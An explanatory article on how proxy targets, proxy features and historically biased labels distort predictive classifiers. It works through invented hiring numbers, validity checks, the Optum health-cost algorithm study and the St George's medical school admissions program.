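# Proxy targets, features and historical bias in predictive classifiers

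## What does a classifier predict, and what is it meant to predict?

A predictive classifier is a rule that sorts people or things into categories, such as "likely to repay" and "unlikely to repay", by comparing them with past cases that have recorded outcomes. Lenders use classifiers to decide on loans, employers use them to filter job applications, and judges in the United States see such risk scores when they decide on bail, sentencing and parole. Developers build classifiers by supervised learning, in which a computer uses many of these past cases to find the pattern that best links the facts of a case to its outcome.

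An employer who wants to hire good salespeople may have only the files of past staff to go on, with their grades, interview scores, sales figures, managers' reviews and late arrivals. None of these directly measures whether someone was a good salesperson, so the employer has to choose one as a proxy. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure that, and so settles for sales figures because they are easier to monitor. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a version in which the employer uses average review scores after two years. The model then estimates how managers would rate a new applicant, and training it does not make that rating a measure of how well the applicant would work.

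Three terms keep these things apart. Ability at the job is a *construct*, a quality the employer cares about and cannot observe directly: on an imaginary scale of 0 to 100 an applicant might stand at 70, and no file would contain the 70. The *true outcome*, written Y, is the event one would predict if somebody could record it without error. Here it is whether a person did the job well over two years, and suppose that 400 of 1,000 past employees did. The *proxy label*, written Y', is the recorded outcome on which the model trains instead, say a manager's rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, which 360 of the 1,000 received. (These numbers, and the others attached to this employer, are invented.)

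Suppose the 360 high ratings went to 320 of the 400 people who did well and to 40 who did not, so that managers overlooked 80 who did well. If those mistakes fell evenly on everyone, they would mostly add noise. But suppose that half the staff are women, that 200 women and 200 men did well, and that managers overlooked 60 of the women and 20 of the men, while overrating 20 of each. Then 40% of the men and 32% of the women have a high rating, although the two groups worked equally well. This is *label bias*, in which the proxy label differs from the true outcome more for some people than for others.

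The gap between what a classifier predicts and what it is meant to predict varies by case. A court can record almost perfectly whether a defendant turned up for trial. Creditworthiness, by contrast, is a concept that lenders made up to decide whom to lend to, as Barocas and colleagues point out, and no measurement could conclusively establish who has it. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) introduced the name "construct space" for such meaningful but unobservable variables. They argued that any claim about the fairness of a whole decision process rests on assumptions about how these variables relate to observable ones.

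### From the files to a decision

Building the employer's classifier takes five steps, and at each of them the record can part from reality.

An employer training a hiring classifier has outcomes only for the people it hired and doesn't know how the rejected applicants would have done, a problem called selective labels. Its data may also come from a different place or time than the one where the classifier will be used. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish the population used to develop a model from the population it is later applied to, and note that data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston thirty years later.

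A *feature* is a recorded fact that the model uses as input, such as an applicant's grade average of 3.4 or interview score of 7. Features, like targets, are often stand-ins. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the examples of IQ for intelligence and the ratio of debt to credit for frugality. Some features also stand in for a *protected trait*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. In the example the trait is sex, with 500 women and 500 men. If 90% of the staff who attended a certain college are women, the college's name is a *proxy feature* for sex, even if it also indicates something about skill.

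Sales, ratings and punctuality could each serve as the label for a good employee, but they would not pick out the same people. A flawed label does more damage than a flawed feature because it is certain to shift the predictions away from the intended construct, whereas a fitting procedure may give a bad feature little weight. Whether a label measures what its users think it measures is a question of construct validity, which social scientists studied long before anyone trained a classifier.

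Fitting a classifier means finding a function of the features x that approximates P(Y' = 1 | X = x), the share of people with those features who have the label. If 30 of 100 past employees with similar grades and interview scores had high ratings, the model's score for such an applicant will be near 30%. The employer wants P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share who have the outcome it cares about, which might be 45%. Collecting more employee files makes the estimate of the 30% steadier but doesn't move it toward 45%.

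Suresh and Guttag illustrate the point with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she adds pictures of women. Her colleague has a model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, that rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes because the new ratings come from the same source as the old ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the general rule that more data cannot fix a poor target.

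**Setting a cutoff.** An employer turns scores into hiring decisions by choosing a cutoff. If hiring a poor worker and missing a good one cost the same, a cutoff of 50% minimises the expected cost; if the poor hire costs more, the cutoff should be higher. But those costs depend on how well people work, while the score is their estimated chance of a high rating from managers. Suppose the features reveal an applicant's sex, and managers' error rates for each sex are those given above, regardless of the other features. Managers give high ratings to 90% of men who do the job well and about 7% of those who don't, so a man with a 50% chance of a high rating has a 52% chance of doing the job well. They recognise only 70% of women who do the job well, so a woman with the same score has a 68% chance. A single 50% cutoff on the score therefore holds women to a higher standard of expected work than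 men.

### Measuring the errors

Developers normally test a model on files they didn't use to fit it. Suppose the 1,000 employees above are such a test set and the model flags 320 of them as good. The employer can see only the bottom row of this table.

| | High rating | No high rating | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the job well | 320, of whom 220 flagged | 80, of whom 4 flagged | 400, of whom 224 flagged |
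| Did not | 40, of whom 36 flagged | 560, of whom 60 flagged | 600, of whom 96 flagged |
| All | 360, of whom 256 flagged | 640, of whom 64 flagged | 1,000, of whom 320 flagged |

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 80% (256 out of 320) when measured against the managers' ratings. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, which is 10% (64 out of 640) by the same measure. Both figures are worse when measured against the true outcome. Precision falls to 70% (224 out of 320), and the false positive rate rises to 16% (96 out of 600). The model flagged nearly everyone the managers overrated and almost nobody they overlooked, and both count as correct when its predictions are scored against the ratings.

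*Calibration* means that a score can be read as a frequency: among people given a score of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. If 50 employees scored 20% and 10 of them had high ratings, the model is calibrated at that score. It remains so even if 15 of the 50 in fact did the job well. (Calibration is a property of the whole set of 50 and gives no guarantee about any one of them.)

Passi and Barocas conclude that when the same process mislabelled the training data and the test data, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. This is true if those are the only data available, but a second, independent measure of the outcome can help reveal the mistakes.

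The same difficulty carries over to tests of fairness between groups. Researchers have proposed dozens, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to three, each demanding that some quantity be equal across groups:

- the acceptance rate, so that the model flags, say, 32% of men and 32% of women;
- the error rates, so that the false positive rate is 10% for both, and likewise the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses;
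- the frequency of the outcome at a given score, so that among people scored at 20%, the same share of men and of women turn out to have it.

The last two criteria refer to an outcome, which in practice is Y'. A model can satisfy either one exactly for ratings and still fail it for actual job performance. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls such criteria meaningless or misleading when the target itself reflects discrimination. The requirement of equal acceptance rates does not depend on the label, but an employer can meet it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women.

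The criteria also conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, because a model that is calibrated for each group will then have different error rates for them unless it predicts perfectly. In the example, the outcome is more common among men (40% against 32%) only because of how the managers rated people, so label bias alone can create the conflict.

### Four sources of unintended discrimination

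Much of the later discussion starts from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's essay *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, posted in 2014 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2016. In 2015 they summarised it for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law. That summary, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, traces unintended discrimination to four points in building a model.

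Bias can enter when *defining the problem*. An employer has to define "the best candidates" in specific, measurable terms, and some definitions may disadvantage a protected group more than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives an example in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Suppose a company counts employees as good if they are rarely late, and people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work. The label then puts them at a disadvantage, even if the lateness records are correct and they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

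*Learning from examples* can carry historical bias into a model in two ways. The examples may contain prejudiced judgments, as when an employer consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or marked down disabled workers who performed as well as others. Or the sample may be skewed. If a firm employs few older people, and those who excel have different credentials from their younger colleagues, the fitted model will give those credentials little weight. Barocas and Selbst add a third case in a footnote. People who are unwelcome in a hostile workplace may really perform worse, so even an accurate record of their work is a product of how others treated them. Correcting the labels would not help there, since Y' and Y agree.

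*Granularity* concerns how finely the features distinguish people. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which may indicate little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from reputable colleges at lower rates, so an employer who relies on reputation alone will overlook competent members of these groups at a higher rate. Better information often exists, but it costs money to collect, and the college's name is already on the application.

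The remaining source, *proxies*, differs from the others because it arises when the model works. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would quit. Where people live is also closely related to race in much of the United States, so Evolv left the distance out, though other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong a feature's correlation with a protected trait must be before it is worrying, or how useful the feature must be to justify keeping it. Leaving out the trait itself seldom solves the problem, because many features that each correlate slightly with sex can together identify it with high accuracy.

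They also considered whether a neutral-looking model could hide deliberate discrimination. They worried less about this because intentional discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way to hide it.

### Who decides what "good" means

Barocas and Selbst argue that better measurement alone would not show the employer who the good employees are, because there are usually many ways to define "good" and reasonable people will disagree about them. One manager values the person who closes the most sales, while another values the person who keeps customers for ten years or trains newcomers. Even the number of sales closed, which seems objective, depends partly on whom customers like to buy from.

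Even in credit, where the target seems obvious, a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as "default", as *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes, and several answers are defensible. Among targets that serve the business equally well, a lender or employer can look for one that produces a smaller gap between groups. Having several defensible targets also makes it risky to rely on just one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) assumes that the ideal target is unobservable and that several recorded outcomes may each be a reasonable proxy for it. It warns that an evaluation that treats one proxy as the ideal target can depend heavily on which proxy is used.

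Sometimes people disagree about the goal itself, and no choice of proxy will resolve that. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Splitting one full scholarship of $20,000 into four smaller awards can attract four wealthier students who pay the rest of their tuition, at the expense of an equally qualified student who needed the whole sum. A critic who thinks financial aid exists to help students in need would object to what the university set out to predict, even if the label measured it well and the model made no errors.

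## How can one judge whether a recorded outcome measures the intended concept?

Psychologists and political scientists cannot observe intelligence or ideology directly, just as an employer cannot directly observe ability at a job. Since the 1950s, they have developed ways to test a measure indirectly. Jacobs and Wallach brought these methods to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between a concept and the way developers chose to measure it.

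One can begin with a *measurement model*, a statement of how a recorded number depends on the thing one wants to know. If a person's height is h, each reading with a ruler might be h + ε, where ε is the error in that reading. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging doesn't remove the error, and a comparison exaggerates the difference between the sexes. Anyone who trains a classifier on a proxy label has assumed some measurement model, often without saying so, and the simplest is that the label equals the intended concept.

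### Reliability

A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results. Random errors make a measure less reliable, while systematic errors make it less valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) also applies this distinction to language models used as judges.

Jacobs and Wallach give the example of value-added models, which many American school districts use to score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so something else was affecting the score. A British benefits system had a similar fault. It calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. The developers could have found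 the problem by moving the window a few days and checking whether the total changed.

The employer could ask a second manager to rate the same staff. If the two disagree about most people, the ratings are a poor label for anything. But agreement does little to show that the ratings are accurate, since two managers who overlook the same 60 good women will agree about all of them. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

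### Kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, and a developer can support it with several kinds of evidence. The weakest is *face validity*, which means that the numbers look plausible. COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, would probably pass this test, even though it counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table lists more demanding kinds, each with a check the employer could run on its ratings.

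| Kind of validity | What it requires | A check on managers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The label covers the whole construct and nothing else | List what good work consists of and ask experienced staff what the ratings miss |
| Convergent | The label agrees with other sound measures of the same construct | Compare the ratings with scores on a sample of real work |
| Discriminant | The label is related to other things only as closely as the construct is | See whether ratings follow sex more closely than the work could explain |
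| Predictive | The label predicts related facts that played no part in making it | See whether highly rated staff keep more customers the next year |
| Consequential | Using the label has acceptable effects | See whether staff start to neglect work that managers don't notice |

Personnel psychologists call a measure of job success a *criterion*, and they have older terms for failures of content validity. A criterion is *deficient* if it misses part of the construct and *contaminated* if it picks up something else. Sales figures are deficient if a good salesperson also trains newcomers, and contaminated if they depend on who got the richest district. Arrests have both faults as a measure of crime, because many crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests are mistaken. Neither fault necessarily biases a measure against a group. For example, leaving out the training of newcomers puts women at a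 disadvantage only if they do more of it than men.

To check convergent validity, one compares the recorded outcome with a measure that people already have reason to trust. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Such a conflict gives the school a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show which measure is wrong.

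Tests of discriminant validity need an expectation about how closely two things should be related. In the United States, socioeconomic status is related to race, so a measure of status uncorrelated with race would be suspect. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* turns such an expectation into a statistical test of whether a model's score predicts several acceptable outcomes better than it predicts a trait it should not track. The test first recalibrates the score for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison.

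The paper applies the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its scores correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with the three outcomes (0.22 to 0.29). A version designed to hide race reduced that correlation to 0.10, below the correlations with the outcomes, but still did not pass. Failing the test is inconclusive, however, because the sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and 93% of the people in these data were white.

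Predictive validity concerns whether a model's score also predicts other outcomes related to the concept, whereas accuracy on held-out files measures only how well the model predicts its own label. Coston and colleagues cite the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare workers use when they decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Its developers trained it to predict whether a child would later be removed from home, then showed that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury. Because hospitals don't decide whom to remove from home, this is good evidence that the score contains information about harm. But it doesn't show that removal is an equally good proxy for harm in rich and poor families.

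Consequential validity differs from the other kinds of validity because it concerns a measure's effects, which can be bad even when the measure is accurate. For example, a designer may measure a wheelchair user's standing height correctly, but a kitchen counter set to suit that height may be unusable. Jacobs and Wallach include consequences partly because measuring something can change it. When schools used value-added scores to decide which teachers to keep, teachers had a reason to "teach to the test", which made the test a worse measure of their teaching.

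### Where the faults come from

A developer who runs these checks may learn that a label is faulty without learning why. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, identify five sources of what they call target variable bias, a systematic difference between the outcome that experts care about and the one in the data:

- *Outcome measurement error* is a gap between the construct and its proxy, as when a court counts new arrests in place of new offences.
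- *Intervention effects* occur when the decision changes the outcome. If a school wants to know who would fail without tutoring, its records show pupils who passed because they had a tutor, and a model that learns from them will rate similar pupils as safe.
- *Selective labels* affect courts as well as employers, because courts can observe new offending before trial only among defendants whom judges released.
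- *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics. If judges released fewer people from one group, the data contain fewer outcomes for that group and the model may predict less well for it.
- *Confounding* occurs when something outside the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A child welfare worker may investigate a family because of what a caller said on the phone, which also bears on the child's risk but appears in no database.

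When a decision does not affect the outcome, as when a model judges whether an online comment is abusive, measurement error is the only one of the five problems that can arise. Hiring, lending and bail decisions do affect what happens next, so all five can arise, and fixing one does not fix the others. For example, even a perfect record of crime would not show what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them.

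Coston and colleagues ask the broader question of whether anyone should build a predictive tool for a given decision at all. They put validity before fairness, because it's hard to say whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts. They group threats to validity into three kinds. In *attribute misalignment*, the features have no plausible connection with the outcome, as in attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces. *Target misalignment* refers to a poor label, and *population misalignment* to an unrepresentative sample.

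They also sketch a five-part set of questions for developers. Developers describe the decision and its aims, then examine construct validity, internal validity (whether there are defensible causal links between the features and the outcome) and external validity (whether the model will work for other people, places and times). Finally, they weigh any problems against other considerations, such as efficiency. The questions are open-ended because a yes-or-no checklist can encourage people to assume the tool will go ahead.

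The most useful approach is to ask what developers would want to know if they could learn anything about the future, and then compare the recorded outcome with that. In child welfare, they might want to know whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The available records only approximate this. They show whether each family was the subject of a second hotline call, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, regardless of the true risk. Removal from home is more serious, but the agency observes it only for families it has investigated. Neither label is better in every respect, because hotline calls have more measurement error and removal data are missing for many families.

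Guerdan and colleagues describe a related thought experiment, the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. A more accurate model cannot solve those remaining concerns.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used. Working with a large academic hospital, they obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims and medical records. With these data they could compare the proxy with more direct measures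 of health, which researchers can rarely do.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

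At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These results are a valuable second check because a blood sugar level, unlike a count of diagnoses, does not depend on doctors' judgments.

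The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly calibrated for both groups, so it looked fair by that measure. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147, and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same particular illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, an accurate forecast of cost would understate their needs.

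All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Black patients may also receive different treatment from doctors or trust them less. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues don't establish how much each cause contributed.

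To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a programme in which patients at the cutoff were equally ill whatever their race. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the difference in illness disappeared. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but a new label would not necessarily produce the same change. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones.

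In a separate test of new labels, the researchers trained three models in the same way except for the outcome each predicted, then compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk. They defined "avoidable" costs as those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
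|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Guerdan and colleagues use the term outcome cross-validation for training a model on one proxy and testing it on others. They count good results on all the proxies as evidence for a label. By that standard total cost did fairly well, and its top group had slightly more of the avoidable costs than the group chosen by predicted illness. A developer looking only at overall performance could easily have approved it, so this check needs to compare demographic groups as well as totals.

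### What happened after the study

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

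PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, and reported that the company was working with the researchers on a correction. Optum also called the study's conclusion "misleading" in a 2019 news report archived in the AI Incident Database. The company said that predicted cost was only one of many factors in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

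The hospital's data give little support to that defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. Doctors corrected some of the algorithm's bias, but much less than a better label would have.

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, about the algorithm in 2019, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. In 2020 Milliman, an actuarial firm, used the study's definition of bias to test its own risk models. The issue extended beyond one product. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

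### When the better measure is also a proxy

The number of chronic conditions a patient had was a better measure than cost, but still imperfect. The programme was for the patients who would benefit most, and the hospital assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues note that finding out who would benefit is a causal question. A very sick patient whom extra nursing cannot help would have a high count but gain little. The count may also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, in which case the true disparity was larger than the study found.

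In other fields there may be no better measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that are unmeasured because of practical barriers, such as health needs, from those that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour. Collecting more data might help, but it could also mean more surveillance of the people the model assesses. Without a sound measure, a developer may end up comparing one flawed proxy with another, which Jacobs and Wallach warn can give false comfort. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests, but this agreement would provide no information about crimes that the police missed.

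Several proxies with different faults are more informative than one. *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness* (Kraus and Kern, 2024) uses a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. The method treats each proxy as a baseline, plus a slope multiplied by the hidden construct, plus an error. Researchers estimate the construct from what the proxies have in common, and can let the baseline and slope differ between groups. If cost understates illness in Black patients, its baseline should be lower or its slope flatter for them than for White patients.

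Kraus and Kern advise against using statistical fit alone to choose between a common scale and a separate scale for each group. Fitting separate scales removes any difference between the groups' averages, including a real one. Black patients in the hospital study had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20, and separate scales would erase that difference. In Kraus and Kern's simulations, a common scale gave smaller errors and better-calibrated scores.

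For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they chose their targets. The interviewees considered validity but would compromise on it to make a model simpler or cheaper, whereas several had firm minimums for predictive performance. One would go ahead only if the model ranked a person with the outcome above a person without it at least 70% of the time. Another had built an essay grader around the field's most popular accuracy measure, then found that the grader never gave the top mark, while some students submitted dozens of attempts to get one. The researchers suggest that data scientists are stricter about accuracy than validity because accuracy comes as a single number.

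People may also disagree about what the label is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach recommend that developers say which meaning of a disputed construct they have chosen, since otherwise an argument about values can look like one about statistics. In NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum said, correctly, that the researchers had confirmed its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". But even an insurer that cared only about its budget would have reason to predict avoidable costs instead, because these programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and save money mainly by preventing emergencies. In the experiment, using avoidable costs as the label raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

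## What does a model learn when past judgments were biased?

The hospital bills that understated Black patients' needs still accurately recorded what was charged. Many other labels record what somebody decided or thought about a person, and a model trained on them learns to repeat those judgments. Three kinds of these labels are common, and prejudice enters each differently.

A *past decision* is a label, such as "admitted" or "rejected", that records only what the selectors did, not a measured outcome. If the selectors were prejudiced, a model that predicts the label perfectly will make the same prejudiced choices. Suresh and Guttag give a medical example in which prescriptions for pain medication stand in for patients' pain. If doctors take some patients' pain less seriously and prescribe less for them, a model trained on the prescriptions will predict that those patients are in less pain.

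A *rating* is an opinion about something the rater has seen, such as a manager's score for a year of work. The rater's prejudices can distort it, as in the hiring example. Prejudice can also affect the work before it is rated, as when a manager gives the best customers to men and then rates everyone's sales honestly.

An *administrative trace* is the record an event leaves in a file, such as a diagnosis, a complaint or an arrest. Bias in these traces often comes from who was observed. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, describe a company that counts factory workers' errors to measure work quality. If one site has stricter inspections, its workers appear to make more errors, which may lead to even more inspections. Illness can instead be undercounted, because a condition that a doctor overlooks leaves no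 trace.

### A program that copied its selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen written applications. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that this initial screening eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, and that about 70% of those who reached an interview received offers. Franglen wanted to save time and apply the same standard to everyone. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and adjusted the program to match. By 1979 its decisions matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

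The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from applicants' surnames and places of birth, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Both were proxies for a protected trait. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, found an administrator using the program and asked him to change one applicant's details. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a woman who was not white, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference matches the penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman.

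Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their race or sex. It published its report on 25 February 1988. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its procedures, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988). The school also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

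The editorial pointed out that the program had added no new prejudice but had reproduced what was already there. The program's high agreement with the panel was therefore no defence. Suppose another program had copied the panel in every respect except its prejudice. It would have interviewed those 60 applicants and, if the number of interviews was fixed, turned away 60 others. It would still have agreed with the panel on 94% of applicants, so the school could not have told the two programs apart by their agreement rates.

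People at the school had several chances to notice the problem. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When staff later questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules would have only a marginal effect and came from past admissions data. The rules did come from that data, which was the source of the problem.

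St George's nevertheless had a better record than most London medical schools. Students with non-European names made up 12% of its student body, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. IEEE Spectrum suggests that St George's was caught because it had written its bias into a program, which gave investigators concrete evidence of a kind that selectors elsewhere did not leave.

### When one group's cases go unrecorded

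St George's had no record of who would have made a good doctor. Labels that record real events can also mislead, if the events are more likely to be recorded for one group than for another. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who have an illness. Doctors have diagnosed 60% of the sick people in group A and 30% of those in group B, and have never diagnosed a healthy person, so the records contain 120 cases from group A and 60 from group B. Suppose also that a classifier flags every sick person and nobody else.

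| Perfect classifier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged people with a diagnosis | 120 | 60 |
| Precision against the diagnoses | 60% | 30% |
| People without a diagnosis | 880 | 940 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 140 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 9.1% | 14.9% |

All 220 apparent false alarms are sick people whom doctors missed. An auditor who had only the diagnoses would wrongly conclude that the classifier was less precise for group B and raised more false alarms there.

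If a model is fitted to the diagnoses, and its features perfectly identify the sick and also reveal each person's group, it will give sick people a score of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, and healthy people a score of zero. These scores are perfectly calibrated against the diagnoses in both groups. But with a cutoff of 50%, the model flags all the sick people in group A and none in group B.

Measured against the records, that model is also more accurate than the perfect classifier, at 93% against 89%. Its predictions differ from the records for 140 people (the 80 undiagnosed cases it flags in group A and the 60 diagnosed cases it misses in group B), while the perfect classifier's differ for 220. A developer who chose the more accurate of the two would choose the one that identifies nobody in group B. Checking error rates would at least reveal the 60 missed diagnoses, but not the 140 undiagnosed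 cases in the group.

Errors that fall equally on both groups do less harm. If doctors had diagnosed 45% of the sick people in each group, the records would contain the same total of 180 cases. Measured against those records, the perfect classifier would appear to have a precision of 45% and a false positive rate of 12.1% in both groups. A fitted model's scores would be too low but would still rank people in the right order, and a lower cutoff would correct for the missing diagnoses.

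Unequal recording can change the order in which a model ranks people. Suppose someone in group A has a 50% chance of being ill and a 30% chance of having a diagnosis, while someone in group B has a 90% chance of being ill but only a 27% chance of having a diagnosis. A model fitted to the diagnoses will rank the person in group A as the higher risk, even though the person in group B is more likely to be ill. Friedler and colleagues also distinguish random noise, which ordinary statistical methods can deal with, from error that differs by group, which requires an assumption about how the groups really compare.

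That assumption cannot be established from any accuracy or fairness score computed on the labels. The same records would exist if group A had 120 sick people and group B had 60, and doctors had diagnosed them all, or if the groups had 200 and 100 sick people and doctors had diagnosed 60% of each. Any score calculated from the features, diagnoses and predictions would be identical in all these cases, so we cannot use it to tell which one is real.

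Researchers can study this problem by damaging good labels and keeping the originals for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with models that outline objects in pictures. In a set of celebrity photographs, raising the level of damage from 50% to 75% appeared to reduce the performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the damaged labels, but the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the originals. A developer who tried to close the gap using the damaged labels could have widened it.

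Brown and Dai's *Label Bias, Label Shift* (2020) found less damage in simulations with artificial data and census records. They gave the two groups equal true rates, then changed some positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group. In some runs they also changed negative labels to positive in the advantaged group. Most of the fairness methods they tested still worked well. With one method, however, models that were fair on the true labels could look unfair on the altered ones when they changed labels in both directions.

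The illness example suggests why the direction of the diagnostic errors matters. When doctors only miss cases, the perfect classifier still finds 100% of the diagnosed people in each group, so any test based on that rate gives the right answer. If doctors also diagnosed some healthy people in group A, the classifier would correctly leave them out but would appear to miss cases there. Some fairness measures can therefore remain reliable under some kinds of label bias, but a developer has to know which kind is present to choose a suitable measure.

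### Accurate records of an unjust world

A model can produce harmful results even when its data are perfectly measured and sampled, because the data reflect the world as it is or was. Suresh and Guttag call this *historical bias*. For example, a perfect measure of crime might still reflect a history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

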